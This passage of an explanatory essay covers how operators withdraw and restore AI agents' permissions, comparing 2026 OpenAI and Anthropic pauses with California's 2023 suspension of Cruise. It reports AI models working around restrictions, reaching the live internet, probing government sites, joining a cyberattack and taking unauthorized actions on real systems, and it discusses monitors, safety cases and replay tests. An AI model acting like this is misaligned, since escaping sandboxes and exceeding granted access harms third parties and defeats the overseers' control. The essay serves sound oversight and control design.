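The operator could let the agent finish the current batch with a permission that covers only that batch and expires within a minute. This makes sense if the job was cancelled. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, even one more batch is a risk, so a separate program with its own credentials should complete or undo the work. The agent can't do this itself because it has just lost the permissions it would need.

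Databases can avoid much of this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction in one database can't unsend an email or reverse a payment at a bank. A driverless car has no equivalent of a transaction and can't safely give up its permission to drive in the middle of a junction, so a withdrawal has to leave it able to reach a safe place to stop.

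### How OpenAI and Anthropic restored access

OpenAI withdrew permissions from its models several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, after it had sometimes worked around restrictions. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. They then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

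The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. The monitor can pause a session, but the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Replays are a sensible condition for restoring access, though they mostly test for failures the company has already seen.

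In July, an OpenAI model was involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. In response, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls while others waited for further changes, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to more secure environments. Reviewing each job takes longer than lifting the whole pause at once, but jobs that are easy to secure don't have to wait for the hardest ones.

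The September pause was broader. OpenAI first stopped the run that had reached the internet, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the security gap and attack the system again in tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

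OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Its research models now train without live internet access, and teams of models test the barriers by trying to get out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Employees can use it with the internet and company systems only after OpenAI has tested its behaviour and checked that monitors can detect unsafe actions. This is a form of safe-set expansion, with a pause available at every stage.

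OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that reached the internet in September. Instead, it planned a new run. This made the ban permanent for that model, although the activity itself was banned only temporarily.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI already had one for the September run, but it relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and the model reached it. Developers who use a safety case to justify restoring access therefore need to test its assumptions by trying to break them.

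Anthropic also withdrew access after its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company reassigned some teams, whose members had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

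### A suspension by a regulator

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which were judging their own systems, Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had to satisfy a regulator. On 2 October 2023, a collision involving one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian, and KQED (2023) reports that the company failed to disclose the full details. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing.

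California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the grounds for suspending Cruise's permits, including findings that its vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement, but did not list them in the public statement. It said it would not reinstate the permits until Cruise had met the requirements to its satisfaction.

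Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could go on collecting evidence about its cars under supervision, unlike a learner under a shrink-only rule. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, nonetheless stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024, while the driverless permits were still suspended.

The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that the DMV's jurisdiction overlaps with that of the California Public Utilities Commission. The city wanted the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. If a company needs approval from two authorities, either can stop it, and both have to agree before it can start again. This makes a wrongful restoration less likely but can prolong a wrongful suspension.

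### Permanent bans and conditional return

The table compares two of these cases with the Flawless Inspector, the learner that permanently removes a grip the first time it breaks a glass.

| | Flawless Inspector | OpenAI, September 2026 | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An algorithm | The developer | A state regulator |
| Evidence | One damage signal | A monitoring alert, then an investigation | A collision and misrepresented safety information |
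| Time to take effect | Before the next try | Over two and a half hours after the alert, for the affected run | 22 days after the collision |
| Condition for return | None | A confirmed fix and further attack tests | Meeting the regulator's requirements |

An operator who can reverse a decision can act on weaker evidence. Suppose only one alert in 20 is real. If every alert led to a permanent ban, 19 out of 20 bans would be mistakes, whereas two-hour pauses would lose 38 hours of harmless work for each real incident, which may be a good trade. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows this logic: staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. An operator limited to permanent bans would have to wait for stronger evidence, and the agent could do more damage in the meantime.

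Circumstances also change as engineers close security gaps and developers replace models. A permanent ban on tool use after the September incident would have applied to later models that had never misbehaved and ran on systems without the original fault. Companies may also be more willing to report faults if they can later regain their permits.

The best argument for permanent bans is that they end requests for restoration. A withdrawn permission is usually valuable to somebody, and the pressure to restore it continues after people forget the incident. If the developer decides whether to restore it, the developer also bears the expense and delay of being cautious. OpenAI writes that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even an impartial reviewer can end up approving an unsafe agent if its owner keeps applying. If each review has an independent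 10% chance of wrongly approving the agent, five applications give it a 41% chance of getting through. Requiring new evidence for each application would help, as would limiting the number of applications.

Operators can combine the two approaches by permanently banning a token or model that they can replace. Under the OAuth standard, a revoked token never works again, and an agent that regains access gets a new one. OpenAI did much the same when it abandoned the model from the September incident but resumed training others. Nobody can then restore access just by lifting the ban, and the operator can decide how much access to grant each replacement.
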